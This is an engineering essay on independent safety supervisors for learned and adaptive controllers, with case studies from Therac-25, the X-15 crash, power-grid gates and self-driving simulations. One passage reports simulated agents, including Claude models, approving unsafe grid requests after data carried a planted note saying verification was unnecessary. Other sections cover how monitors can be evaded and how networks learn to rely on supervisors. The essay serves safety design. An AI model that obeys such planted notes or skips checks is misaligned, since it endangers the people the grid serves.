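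Confidence in the machine's own protections also slowed the response. The first known overdose was in June 1985 at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. The physicist there asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without the scanning that spreads it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the next month, AECL blamed a microswitch, modified it and told users the machine was safer. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there had been impossible.

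In March 1986 the machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient. AECL suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem, but nobody could find one. The machine went back into service on 7 April and overdosed a second patient four days later. Investigators then found a software error. The sixth overdose came after that discovery, in Yakima in January 1987.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and tested the software. But the final repair addressed the dependence with a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as an independent safety mechanism against many possible hardware failures and software errors.

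However, a physically separate backup can still depend on the system it supervises. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use. If the vessel's emergency relay opens only on a command from the main computer, it adds no protection against a fault in that computer.

### Separate teams and similar mistakes

A designer might instead commission a second program from a different team. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how independent such programs are in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all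 the versions on a million random inputs and checked their answers against a reference program.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with only about 130 if the failures had been independent. In the worst cases, eight versions failed on the same input.

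These counts also give a rough value for β. An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs, which is about 2 per cent of an average version's failures. A second version was therefore well worthwhile, but multiplying the two failure rates predicts less than one joint failure in the million inputs.

Some inputs were harder to handle than others, and different students made mistakes on the same ones without copying one another. Every version also came from the same specification, so an error there could have affected all 27. According to Leveson and Turner, such errors in the software's requirements cause most computer-related accidents, rather than errors in its code.

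The reasons for the joint failures also apply to neural networks, although the experiment did not test any. Suppose the vessel's operator trains a second network to check the first, using the same records of past batches. The records include no small batch in a cold room, so neither network has learned to handle one. The second network may approve the first one's mistake even if it has a different structure. Two language models trained on much of the same text could both get the same question wrong for the same reason.

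For a fault of this kind, β could be close to 1, and agreement between the two models would be weak evidence that they are right. Training the second network on different records would help if those records included the missing cases. A supervisor that adds stored heat to the measured temperature is a more reliable check because it does not depend on the batch records.

### Shared computers and power supplies

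A power failure or an overheated processor can stop a controller and its supervisor at once, even if their software has nothing in common. *AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026), a prototype of a remotely driven wheelchair, illustrates how such dependencies remain despite a deliberate attempt to separate the two. A small general-purpose computer handles the cameras, the network connection and the remote driver's commands, while a separate microcontroller operates the motors and enforces the safety rules. The microcontroller runs a single loop, with no file system or network software that could crash.

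The main computer should send the microcontroller a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds. After five missed beats, the microcontroller should stop driving the motors, and a second later it should apply the brake. This handles a crash of the main computer, but not faults that affect both devices. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the two still share power and wiring on the prototype. The design calls for separate supplies so that a surge in the motors cannot reset the electronics, but the prototype does not have them.

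The emergency stop has a less obvious weakness because its button bypasses the main computer but still works through the microcontroller. If the microcontroller freezes with the motors running, it may not respond to the main computer, the occupant's joystick or the emergency button. Chandra and colleagues list a frozen output as an unresolved problem and say that the prototype has no hardwired way to cut drive power. A button that physically disconnected the motors would work even if both computers had failed.

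Sharing a power supply can be harmless if losing power leaves the plant safe. The vessel's designer can choose a heater relay and a spring-loaded cooling valve that both open when power is lost. A power failure then stops the network and the supervisor but also starts the fallback. This does not help if the voltage drops enough to corrupt the computers but not enough to open the relay. The same approach would not work for an aircraft, which needs power to stay under control.

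### A checker that relies on the controller's evidence

Information is the hardest shared resource to notice, because the controller and the supervisor can run on different computers and still rely on the same data. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the effect of shared data in a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. Solar plants raise the local voltage when they export power, and the voltage must stay below 1.05 times its nominal value. An agent, such as a language model, submits requests to let some plants export more. A supervisor, which Xia calls a gate, tests each request on a computer model of the network and approves it if the predicted voltage is within the limit.

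The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the network's state, which is based partly on readings from the solar plants. Xia simulated an attacker who falsifies those readings just enough to make an unsafe request look safe. Few other instruments measure the same quantities, so the false values barely affect the usual tests for bad data. In half of the cases, the attacker could do this without changing any reported voltage by more than about half a per cent.

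| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence as the agent, with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Same evidence, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same evidence, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants for their readings again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

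Without the attack, the first gate would have rejected 99 per cent of the same unsafe requests, so its logic was not at fault. The safety margins amount to tuning, and they worked only by making the gate useless. Asking for the readings again did not help because the attacker could repeat the false values. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so the rejection rates would be lower in ordinary operation.

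The independent gate takes readings from up to four customer electricity meters in the area that the request would affect most. At each meter it checks that

*y* + Δ*v* ≤ *V*<sub>max</sub>

where *y* is the measured voltage, Δ*v* is the rise that the computer model predicts from the request, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the limit. The gate can also try part of the change first and compare the actual rise with the prediction.

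Xia also fed the same four meter readings into the shared estimate, where they competed with the falsified data. With thresholds set so that both gates had similar rates of false rejection, the gate using the improved estimate approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, while the gate that checked the readings directly approved 8 per cent. A trusted reading therefore has to be able to overrule the other evidence, not just be averaged with it.

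The separation was also less complete than it looked, because the gate still got Δ*v* from the computer model, which used the solar plants' reports of their own output. An attacker who exploited this got 87 per cent of unsafe requests past the independent gate. Xia closed this route by calculating Δ*v* from the operator's own commands, after which attacks designed for the gate succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Ordinary errors in the records could also cause the model and the gate to fail together. If the records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the model is wrong, and the gate's meter checks can be wrong too. In these cases the gate approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests.

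Xia also tested three Claude models as agents with access to the meters. They usually checked the meters without being told to, and without a gate they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests under attack. But when the data included a note that no verification was necessary, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests. With the gate enforced outside the agent, none of 261 unsafe requests caused a violation under this type of attack, including those with the note.

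In a further test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool, and they did so in at least 93 per cent of episodes. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from the gate's own mistakes. The case for enforcement is that it does not depend on whether the agent calls the gate, which could change with a different model or a more persuasive note. All these results come from a simulation of one network, and the language-model trials had only 50 cases per condition.

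### Two states that look the same

Some dependencies leave the supervisor with too little information, however it uses that information. Theorem 2 of Wan and colleagues puts a limit on what any supervisor can do in this situation. It compares two possible states of the plant, *x* and *x*′, and an action that is acceptable in *x* but not in *x*′. Three quantities matter:

- *u*, the supervisor's usefulness: the probability that it admits the action when the state is *x*
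- *ᾱ*, its error rate: an upper limit on the probability that it admits any unacceptable action when the state is *x*′
- *δ*, the difference between the two states in what the supervisor can observe, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable)

The theorem is then

*u* ≤ *ᾱ* + *δ*

The proof takes two steps. In state *x*′, admitting the action is an error, so the supervisor does it with probability at most *ᾱ*. Its decision depends only on what it observes (and perhaps on its own random choices), so moving from *x*′ to *x* can raise the probability of admitting the action by at most *δ*. (Wan and colleagues write 1 − *u* as β, which has nothing to do with the beta factor.)

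Suppose the vessel's thermometer reads 150 °C. In state *x* the reading is correct, but in state *x*′ the thermometer reads 45 °C low and the mixture is at 195 °C. Full power is acceptable in *x* and dangerous in *x*′. If the supervisor has no other information, *δ* is 0 and the theorem gives *u* ≤ *ᾱ*. If the supervisor allows full power at most 0.1 per cent of the time in *x*′, it can allow it at most 0.1 per cent of the time in *x*, so the vessel would almost never heat up.

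A second reading from the same thermometer leaves *δ* at 0, just as repeated readings from the falsified solar plants did not help Xia's gate. An independent second thermometer raises *δ*. If it distinguishes the two states well enough to raise *δ* to 0.95, the supervisor can admit full power up to 95.1 per cent of the time in state *x* with the same error rate.

A vessel with one thermometer can still be safe under the theorem, because the error rate *ᾱ* applies when the thermometer is already wrong, which may be rare enough for the operator to accept. Wan and colleagues describe other ways to avoid the problem. Designers can show in advance that the bad state cannot occur, for example by proving that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 2 °C. The supervisor can also admit only actions that are acceptable in both states, or switch to the fallback. More computing power or a better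 algorithm does not help if the readings are the same in both states.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows how many independent measurements a supervisor needs when some may be deliberately falsified. It considers mobile phone networks, where some measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own. If the attacker can falsify *q* measurements, those left after removing any 2*q* must still determine the part of the state that matters for safety. If measurements are otherwise free of noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to guarantee safety without interrupting a plant that is well within its limits.

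Thermometers illustrate the reason for the factor of two. If one of two thermometers may be wrong and they read 150 and 195 °C, either could be the wrong one. With three, the two correct thermometers agree and outvote the third. Three thermometers meet the condition because removing any two still leaves one that measures the temperature.

Al-Eryani also considers what to do when the condition fails. The supervisor can act on the worst state consistent with its readings. With two thermometers, it would assume 195 °C and cut the heater. This keeps the plant safe, but someone who controls one thermometer can then stop production at will. A better option is a set of trusted measurements that are sufficient by themselves, because the number of false readings elsewhere then doesn't matter. For the vessel, one well-protected thermometer wired only to the supervisor could be more useful than several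 whose readings pass through the network's computer.

### Letting the two channels cooperate

A strictly separated supervisor ignores all of the learned component's outputs, so it may intervene when there is no danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergistic Simplex* that the supervisor can safely use some of these outputs, although safety standards prohibit this. Their team includes Lui Sha, who helped develop the original Simplex architecture.

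One application is a self-driving car in which a neural network drives and a conventional program looks for obstacles with a laser scanner. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, stops the car whenever the conventional program finds a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed. But that program has no information about lane positions, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked beside the road. In Synergistic Simplex, the program gets the lane positions from the neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

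Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 10 runs in each condition and a fault that made the network miss the obstacle. With an obstacle in the next lane, the earlier version completed the route in one run and Synergistic Simplex in seven, and neither collided. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time when the network ran alone and stopped in time under both supervised versions.

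When the supervisor rejects a plan, it can also report to the planner which limits the plan broke, so the planner can try again. Feedback in this direction is easy to justify because the supervisor checks the new plan too and uses its own safe action if it rejects that one. In a separate simulation, cars with this feedback completed 29 of 39 routes.

The flow from the network to the supervisor needs a stricter rule. Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph in which an arrow means that one function depends on another's output. The supervisor may use a learned function only if no chain of arrows, in either direction, connects that function to the one the supervisor guards. A supervisor that guards obstacle detection may therefore use lane detection, because neither function depends on the other. It may not use an earlier step that feeds the obstacle detector, because an error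 there could mislead both. Bansal and colleagues prove that under this rule the supervisor still protects against a fault confined to obstacle detection.

Their rule does not exclude common causes, though. Two functions can have no chain of arrows between them and still depend on the same camera or the same early layers of a network. In the experiment, the lane positions and the obstacle detections came from the same sensors and the same end-to-end network. Fog or an unusual road surface could make the network both miss the obstacle and misplace the lane boundary. The supervisor would then detect the obstacle with its laser scanner but treat it as being in another lane.

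Bansal and colleagues calculate the added risk when both functions are faulty. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, *f*₂ the probability that an unguarded obstacle fault does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the supervisor. The probability of an unsafe action is *f*₁ with strict separation and

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

with cooperation. If *f*₁ is 0.2, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, cooperation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.56. Without any supervisor it would be 0.92.

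Bansal and colleagues reply that the guarantee never covered this case. Even with strict separation, a car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic, so lane detection has to work anyway, as the brakes do. That is reasonable if the car has a dependable lane detector, but it adds the lane detector, here a neural network, to the part of the system that engineers have to trust. The experiments assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they did not test the situation in which cooperation is most dangerous.

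Wan and colleagues distinguish unverified information that can only shrink the set of actions the supervisor admits, which is safe to share, from information that can enlarge it. If the vessel's network predicts an unusual reaction and the supervisor lowers the temperature limit in response, a false prediction reduces production somewhat but cannot overheat the mixture. In Synergistic Simplex, lane positions enlarge the set, because they let the car keep going where the supervisor would otherwise have stopped it. They therefore raise the same problem as the vessel's override flag, unless they come from a separately verified lane detector with its own camera.

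## Safety limits and controllers that change by learning

The vessel's limits have so far been numbers that engineers chose, checked and left alone. A supervisor with its own sensors and full authority over the heater can still fail if learning moves the boundary it enforces, or changes the behaviour that the boundary has to contain. This can happen in four ways:

- The supervisor is itself a learned component, or it adjusts its own threshold to raise production.
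- The limit exists only as a penalty in the network's training.
- The controller goes on adapting while the plant runs, without an effective bound.
- Engineers retrain the network and leave the supervisor as it was.

### Supervisors that learn

Designers may be tempted to use a learned supervisor when they cannot write the safe envelope as an equation. One common kind, an operating-domain detector, checks whether the system is in the conditions its designers intended. A driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather might use satellite positioning to find its location and a camera to check for darkness, fog or rain. Another kind, a novelty detector, looks for inputs unlike the training data. The National Academies want every learned component to have one, but warn that both kinds also produce errors when they rely on learned perception.

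A novelty detector tends to miss the same inputs that the controller handles wrongly. It compares the network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of familiar ones, but a network need not learn to represent anything that does not help with its task. Suppose the pressure in the vessel hardly varied in the training records, so the network learned to ignore it. If a contaminated batch then starts to give off gas and heat, the pressure rises but the network's internal representation barely changes. As a result, the network issues the wrong command and the detector does not flag the input.

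The probability that matters is therefore a conditional one:

*P*(undetected failure) = *P*(network fails) × *P*(detector misses it, given that the network fails)

If the network mishandles one batch in 1,000 and the detector missed 5 per cent of the novelties in its tests, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one undetected failure in 20,000 batches. But if the detector catches only 40 per cent of the batches that the network actually mishandles, the true rate is about one in 1,700.

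Tests cannot easily reveal the difference, because engineers who have a novel example usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer novel. The National Academies suggest holding back some known novelties for testing, but the result is valid only if future novelties resemble them. Operating-domain detectors are easier to test because engineers can collect examples from just outside the domain, preferably with separate teams for training and testing. The engineers still have to choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure from the domain without too many false alarms.

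A conventional supervisor can become just as unreliable if it adjusts its own threshold to avoid needless stops. Suppose the vessel's supervisor cuts the heater at 191.5 °C, and raises this threshold by 0.1 °C whenever it intervenes and the batch turns out well. After 85 such interventions, the threshold is 200 °C, which leaves no margin for stored heat. A necessary intervention ends the same way as a needless one, with the mixture below 200 °C, so the supervisor raises the threshold after both, as if each had been needless. Engineers can tell the two cases apart only by working out what would have happened without the intervention.

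A learned detector can be used safely if it can lower the vessel's threshold but never raise it above 191.5 °C. If it misses a novel condition, the ordinary protection still applies, and if it gives a false alarm, the only loss is production. Wan and colleagues draw the same distinction for unverified information in general.

### A limit that exists only as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, designers often express a limit as a penalty that they subtract from the reward. Training can then produce a controller that violates the limit when doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

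Suppose the vessel's network can choose a faster heating profile that saves €200 a batch but takes the mixture past 200 °C once in 1,000 batches. The designers set a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. The faster profile changes the expected reward per batch by

200 − 0.001 × 100,000 = +100

so a well-trained network will choose it. More generally, if *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of a violation and *λ* the penalty, the risk pays whenever

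*p* < *g*/*λ*

With a penalty of €100,000, a gain of €200 is worth any risk below one in 500. Raising the penalty to €1 million lowers that threshold to one in 5,000. Any finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking, and the designers may not know which ones, because that depends on gains the network finds through learning.

In practice, the penalty often has less effect than the formula suggests. If training covers 500 batches with the faster profile, there is a 61 per cent chance that none exceeds 200 °C, in which case the training data contain no evidence of any risk. Many training methods also discount later rewards. A discount of 1 per cent per second reduces the penalty for a violation 40 seconds after the wrong command to about two thirds of its full value. If the penalty is very large, the network may instead learn not to heat the vessel at all, because that avoids the penalty. *Survey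 on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) adds that agents trained with the same reward can behave differently depending on the random numbers used at the start of training, so the same penalty does not reliably produce the same limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning removes the need to guess the price. The designers set a maximum average rate of violations, *d*, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the network meets it:

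*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*v* − *d*))

*v* is the violation rate measured in training, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. When *v* exceeds the limit *d*, the penalty goes up. This is an improvement, but it limits only the average violation rate. Suppose *d* is one violation in 10,000 batches. The network can meet that limit by using the faster profile for one batch in ten, and each of those batches is as dangerous as before.

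The other two methods check every command while the plant runs. Shielding removes any action that a model of the plant shows could lead to a violation, and is in effect a supervisor that engineers may also use during training. A control barrier function is a formula, *h*(*x*), that measures how far the plant is from the edge of the recoverable set. The supervisor allows a command only if the margin does not shrink too fast:

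*h*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>)

where *k* counts the control cycles and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *h* starts at zero or more, it can never become negative, because each value is at least a fixed fraction of the one before.

For the vessel, *h* can be 200 − (*T* + *R*), where *T* is the temperature and *R* is the further rise from stored heat. Suppose *γ* is 0.1 and the heater has been at full power, so that *R* is 8 °C and *T* rises by 0.5 °C a second. At 187 °C the margin *h* is 5 °C and is allowed to shrink by at most 0.5 °C in the next second, so full power is just acceptable. Above 187 °C, the supervisor reduces the power further as the margin shrinks. The simpler formula 200 − *T* would not work, because it leaves out the stored heat.

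| Method | Rule for the vessel | Violations if the faster profile pays |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Each violation costs €100,000 | 1 in 1,000 batches |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | At most 1 violation in 10,000 batches on average | Up to 1 in 10,000 batches |
| Shielding | No command may take the vessel out of the recoverable set | None, if the model and sensors are right |
| Control barrier function | The margin may shrink by at most 10 per cent a second | None, if the model and sensors are right |

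These figures follow from the assumptions in the example, but published reviews make the same distinction. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees for each family of methods. For reinforcement learning without a model of the plant, it lists "none intrinsic". For reinforcement learning with a learned model, it lists barrier functions, safety filters and constrained training, and classes the last as a soft constraint.

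In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) took controllers for a simulated cruise control that could hit the car in front and trained them for another 200,000 steps with STLGym, a tool that builds a safety rule into reinforcement learning. All of the resulting controllers still had collisions in tests, and in some runs the reward also fell substantially. More training might have helped, but the method provides no way to tell how much would be enough.

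Penalties are still useful alongside a hard limit. A network that has learned to avoid high temperatures will seldom trigger the supervisor, which improves production and means that safety depends on the supervisor less often.

### The X-15 and its adaptive gain

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket aircraft broke up during its return from high altitude, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014). The adaptive system used 1960s electronics and no machine learning in the modern sense, but it changed its own settings throughout the flight.

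It had to deal with a plant that changed enormously. Moving the X-15's tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at 350,000 feet and a strong effect lower down. A controller that damps unwanted rotation has a gain, *K*, which is the number of degrees that the tail moves for each degree per second of rotation. If *L* is the effectiveness of the tail, the strength of the whole loop depends on

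*K* × *L*

The aircraft wobbles if this product is too small, and if it is too large, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates. *K* has to fall as *L* rises during the descent.

Most aircraft measure the air and look up a suitable gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's system instead raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. It did not need air measurements or accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

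The adaptive system worked well for most of its 65 flights. For flights out of the atmosphere, pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s because it damped oscillations earlier in the descent and reduced their workload. It also handled substantial changes to the aircraft, including an experimental coating that made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. Its estimated mean time between failures was 200 hours, twice that of the fixed-gain system.

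Its weakness was that it inferred the right gain from one small signal, and other things could imitate or hide that signal:

- Electrical noise and vigorous movements of the stick resembled the oscillation, so the gain fell when the aircraft still needed damping.
- Slack in the mechanical controls hid the oscillation, so the gain could stay at its maximum while the tail became more effective.
- Large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain went up when it should have gone down.

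The last flight began to go wrong one minute after launch. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the trouble to electrical arcing from the motor of a wingtip experiment, which disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while the flight controller kept saying that the flight looked good. The aircraft gradually turned away from its direction of travel. According to Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, it went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, and Adams reported a spin.

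After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and NASA explains that saturation in one could therefore leave no control in the other. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

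Barshi and colleagues blame the untested experimental equipment, not the adaptive system, for starting this accident. They think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the oscillating tail. Adams should have switched off the adaptive system when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but he apparently forgot under an extremely high workload.

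The adaptive gain had a maximum, but that maximum suited near-vacuum, where *L* was almost zero. In the incidents that NASA analysed, the pitch gain was at its maximum and far above what the aircraft could tolerate in the denser air. The same limit applied throughout the flight, so it gave little protection where the aircraft most needed it.

The aircraft had fixed-gain channels that could have been the basis of a fallback. They ran in parallel with the adaptive channels, and their gains were good enough for an emergency anywhere in the flight envelope. But they set only a minimum for the total gain. Monitoring circuits could disengage the adaptive channels after certain electronic failures, and an interlock guarded against excessive gain if a gain-changing circuit failed, but neither protected against a working circuit that settled on the wrong gain.

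### Adaptation that needs permission

Samizo-AITL's list of forbidden patterns bans adaptive control that is always on. The alternative is to let the adaptive part propose changes and have a trusted part decide whether to apply them. Suppose the vessel's ordinary controller adjusts its own gain to suit each batch. A bounded version could work like this:

1. The adaptive part proposes a new gain but cannot write it to the controller.
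2. The trusted part checks the proposal against the range that engineers have tested for the present temperature and batch size.
3. It refuses any change while the heater is at full power, two thermometers disagree or the fallback is in control, because the vessel's response then says little about the gain.
4. It applies a small step and waits for the vessel to settle before it considers another.
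5. If the conditions for adapting no longer hold and the vessel is behaving unexpectedly, it restores the last tested gain.

The range in step 2 must depend on the plant's state, as the X-15 shows. Step 3 addresses saturation, since a controller at its limit cannot produce the response its gain requires. Step 4 guards against the instability that unplanned switching between controllers can cause.

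These rules have drawbacks. A maximum gain that depends on air density would have required the X-15 to measure the air, which its designers had worked to avoid. It used its ordinary pressure instruments only below 80,000 feet. Bounds also prevent adaptation in some of the situations where it is most valuable, because a damaged aircraft may need a gain that nobody tested on an intact one. NASA test pilot James Less describes flight tests of adaptive control on an F-18 fighter, intended to make flying safer after structural damage or the failure of a control surface.

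Researchers in adaptive control also dispute that the X-15 accident discredits the whole approach. A caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the accident to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", and adds that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has since validated a much more robust one. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-examines the accident using a modern adaptive controller that accounts for actuator saturation. The researchers' objection is fair, because a proof that an adaptive controller stays stable even when its actuators saturate is itself a kind of bound. But the proof covers a certain range of plants and disturbances, so a trusted part still has to detect when the aircraft has left that range.

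### Retraining under an unchanged supervisor

Engineers retrain most learned controllers between releases rather than letting them adapt during operation. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found that, in one case, engineers could not justify leaving the supervisor unchanged after retraining just because they had already tested it and the new network was better than the old one.

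The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, to train a single neural network to do all the driving, without separate modules. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training. The supervisor was a conventional program with its own laser scanner that braked if it predicted a collision, and it stayed the same for all five versions.

Each version drove 2,400 test trips, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. It first drove each trip without the supervisor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded trip with the supervisor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, to see whether it would have prevented that crash. This limit also kept the supervisor from causing accidents by braking unnecessarily, which gave it some advantage over a real one.

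If *r* is the number of crashes per kilometre without the supervisor and *c* is its coverage, the share of those crashes that it prevents, the rate for the complete car is

*r* × (1 − *c*)

With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the supervisor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
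| Share of those crashes that the supervisor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the supervisor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Extra training cut the network's own crash rate by 26 per cent, but the car crashed 18 per cent more often when the network and supervisor ran together. The network had learned to handle many of the situations where the supervisor used to help. The remaining crashes were harder for the supervisor to prevent, and the share it missed rose from 25 to 40 per cent.

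With the supervisor, version 5 did worse than version 2 at all four traffic levels, though only slightly at the easiest. An engineer who measured the supervisor's coverage with version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The actual figure was 0.174, making the prediction 39 per cent too low.

These numbers are weak evidence about real cars. Even the best version crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres on its own, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often. Training also helped overall, since with the supervisor, version 5 was safer than version 1 at every traffic level. Every version was also safer with the supervisor than alone. Measured coverage applies only to the controller and supervisor that were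 tested together, so engineers who rely on it have to test the pair again after each retraining.

This is consistent with the theorem of Wan and colleagues, in which retraining the untrusted controller leaves the bound on violations unchanged. Their bound already allows for the worst possible controller, whereas the simulated car's supervisor had no such guarantee. It missed between a quarter and nearly half of the hazards it met, so the result depended on which hazards the network happened to create. A supervisor needs a low worst-case bound, not just evidence from an average, to stay as it is when the network changes.

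A bound meant to cover the worst case can also reflect only the conditions in which its data were recorded. The vessel's supervisor allows for a further rise of 8 °C after the heater goes off. Suppose engineers took that figure from records of 500 batches, all run by the old network, which never held full power for more than a minute. A retrained network might hold it for three minutes, making the heating element hotter and producing a further rise of 11 °C. The supervisor would then act 3 °C too late, although nobody had changed it. Engineers could avoid this by calculating the rise from the most heat the element can store, which does not depend on the network.

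### Training with the supervisor switched on

Engineers often keep the supervisor on during training because a network learning on a real plant will make dangerous mistakes. But this changes what the network learns. Suppose the vessel's network proposes full power at 192 °C and the supervisor cuts the heater. The mixture stays below 200 °C, so the network receives no penalty that would train it to stop making such proposals. Lost production may make them slightly less likely, but its effect is much smaller than that of a ruptured vessel. Over many batches, the network can learn to heat at full power until the supervisor cuts the heater.

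A network trained with the supervisor on looks safe in tests with the supervisor on, but the supervisor has to act more often. Suppose the supervisor fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If a network trained on its own needs the supervisor in one batch in 100, there will be one accident in a million batches. If a network trained with the supervisor needs it in every batch, there will be one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the risk, even though the supervisor is the same and the training record is no worse.

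Penalising the network whenever the supervisor rejects a command removes the incentive to rely on the supervisor, but it may create the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found. A network trained on the supervisor's alarms will learn to avoid the hazards the supervisor can detect, so a larger share of the remaining hazards will be ones the supervisor misses. Terrosi and colleagues leave this as a question for future experiments, but the possibility is a reason to train the network on more than the supervisor's alarms.

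Whichever method the engineers choose, they can measure the network's dependence on the supervisor by running each new version in simulation without it, as Terrosi and colleagues did. The vessel's operator can also count the supervisor's interventions in each batch. A sudden rise after retraining suggests that the network has begun to rely on the supervisor, while a fall might mean that the network is safer or that the supervisor misses its remaining errors.

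### Proving that a learned controller is safe

The strongest argument against a general ban on learned limits is that engineers can sometimes prove a learned component correct after training, and then it matters little how the component was found. Sha's sorting example works on the same principle.

One example is a learned barrier function, where a network proposes a formula for *h*(*x*) and a separate program checks that wherever *h* is zero or more, the plant is inside its safe envelope and some available command satisfies the barrier condition. If the check finds a state where this fails, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check. If the check covers every state in the region and finds no failures, the formula is as trustworthy as one derived by hand, provided that the checking program and the plant model are correct. Testing a large sample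 of states would not be enough, because the formula could fail at states between them.

Kresse and colleagues apply the same idea to the controller itself. Their method, ReachECO, repairs a trained controller that has failed verification. It works on controllers that divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and give one action for each cell. The repair goes as follows:

1. Starting from every permitted initial state, the program calculates all the states that the plant could reach in the next step. It rounds outwards, so that it includes some unreachable states but never omits a reachable one.
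2. If any of these states is unsafe, the program looks for a different action in the cell that led there.
3. If no action helps, the mistake came earlier, so the program goes back a step and looks for a change that keeps the plant safe for longer.
4. The program combines the changes so that each cell still has a single action, and repeats the calculation from the earliest step affected.
5. The process ends when the set of reachable states stops growing, which proves safety for all time, when the program reaches its limit on the number of steps, or when it reports that it could not find a repair.

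This method differs from blocking the last bad action because it goes back in step 3. Blocking the last action does not help if the plant has already left the recoverable set. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe up to the limit it reports, and that the method always finishes.

In the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. It took about 19 seconds when given only the rule that a collision was unsafe, and about 2 seconds when also given the exact boundary beyond which a collision was unavoidable. The repair also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining could also produce a provably safe controller if the engineers supplied that boundary and verified the result each time. But with the same type of controller, retraining changed 97 per cent of the behaviour that Kresse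 and colleagues measured, compared with 8 per cent for the repair. A small change is valuable because existing tests remain relevant to the behaviour that the repair leaves unchanged.

Another controller, for steering a simulated car, had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, this supports a failure probability below about 0.3 per cent per run. Verification still found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Some of these cells were in regions that the test runs almost never visited. The tests alone could not show whether the violation was real but rare or came from the outward rounding in the calculation.

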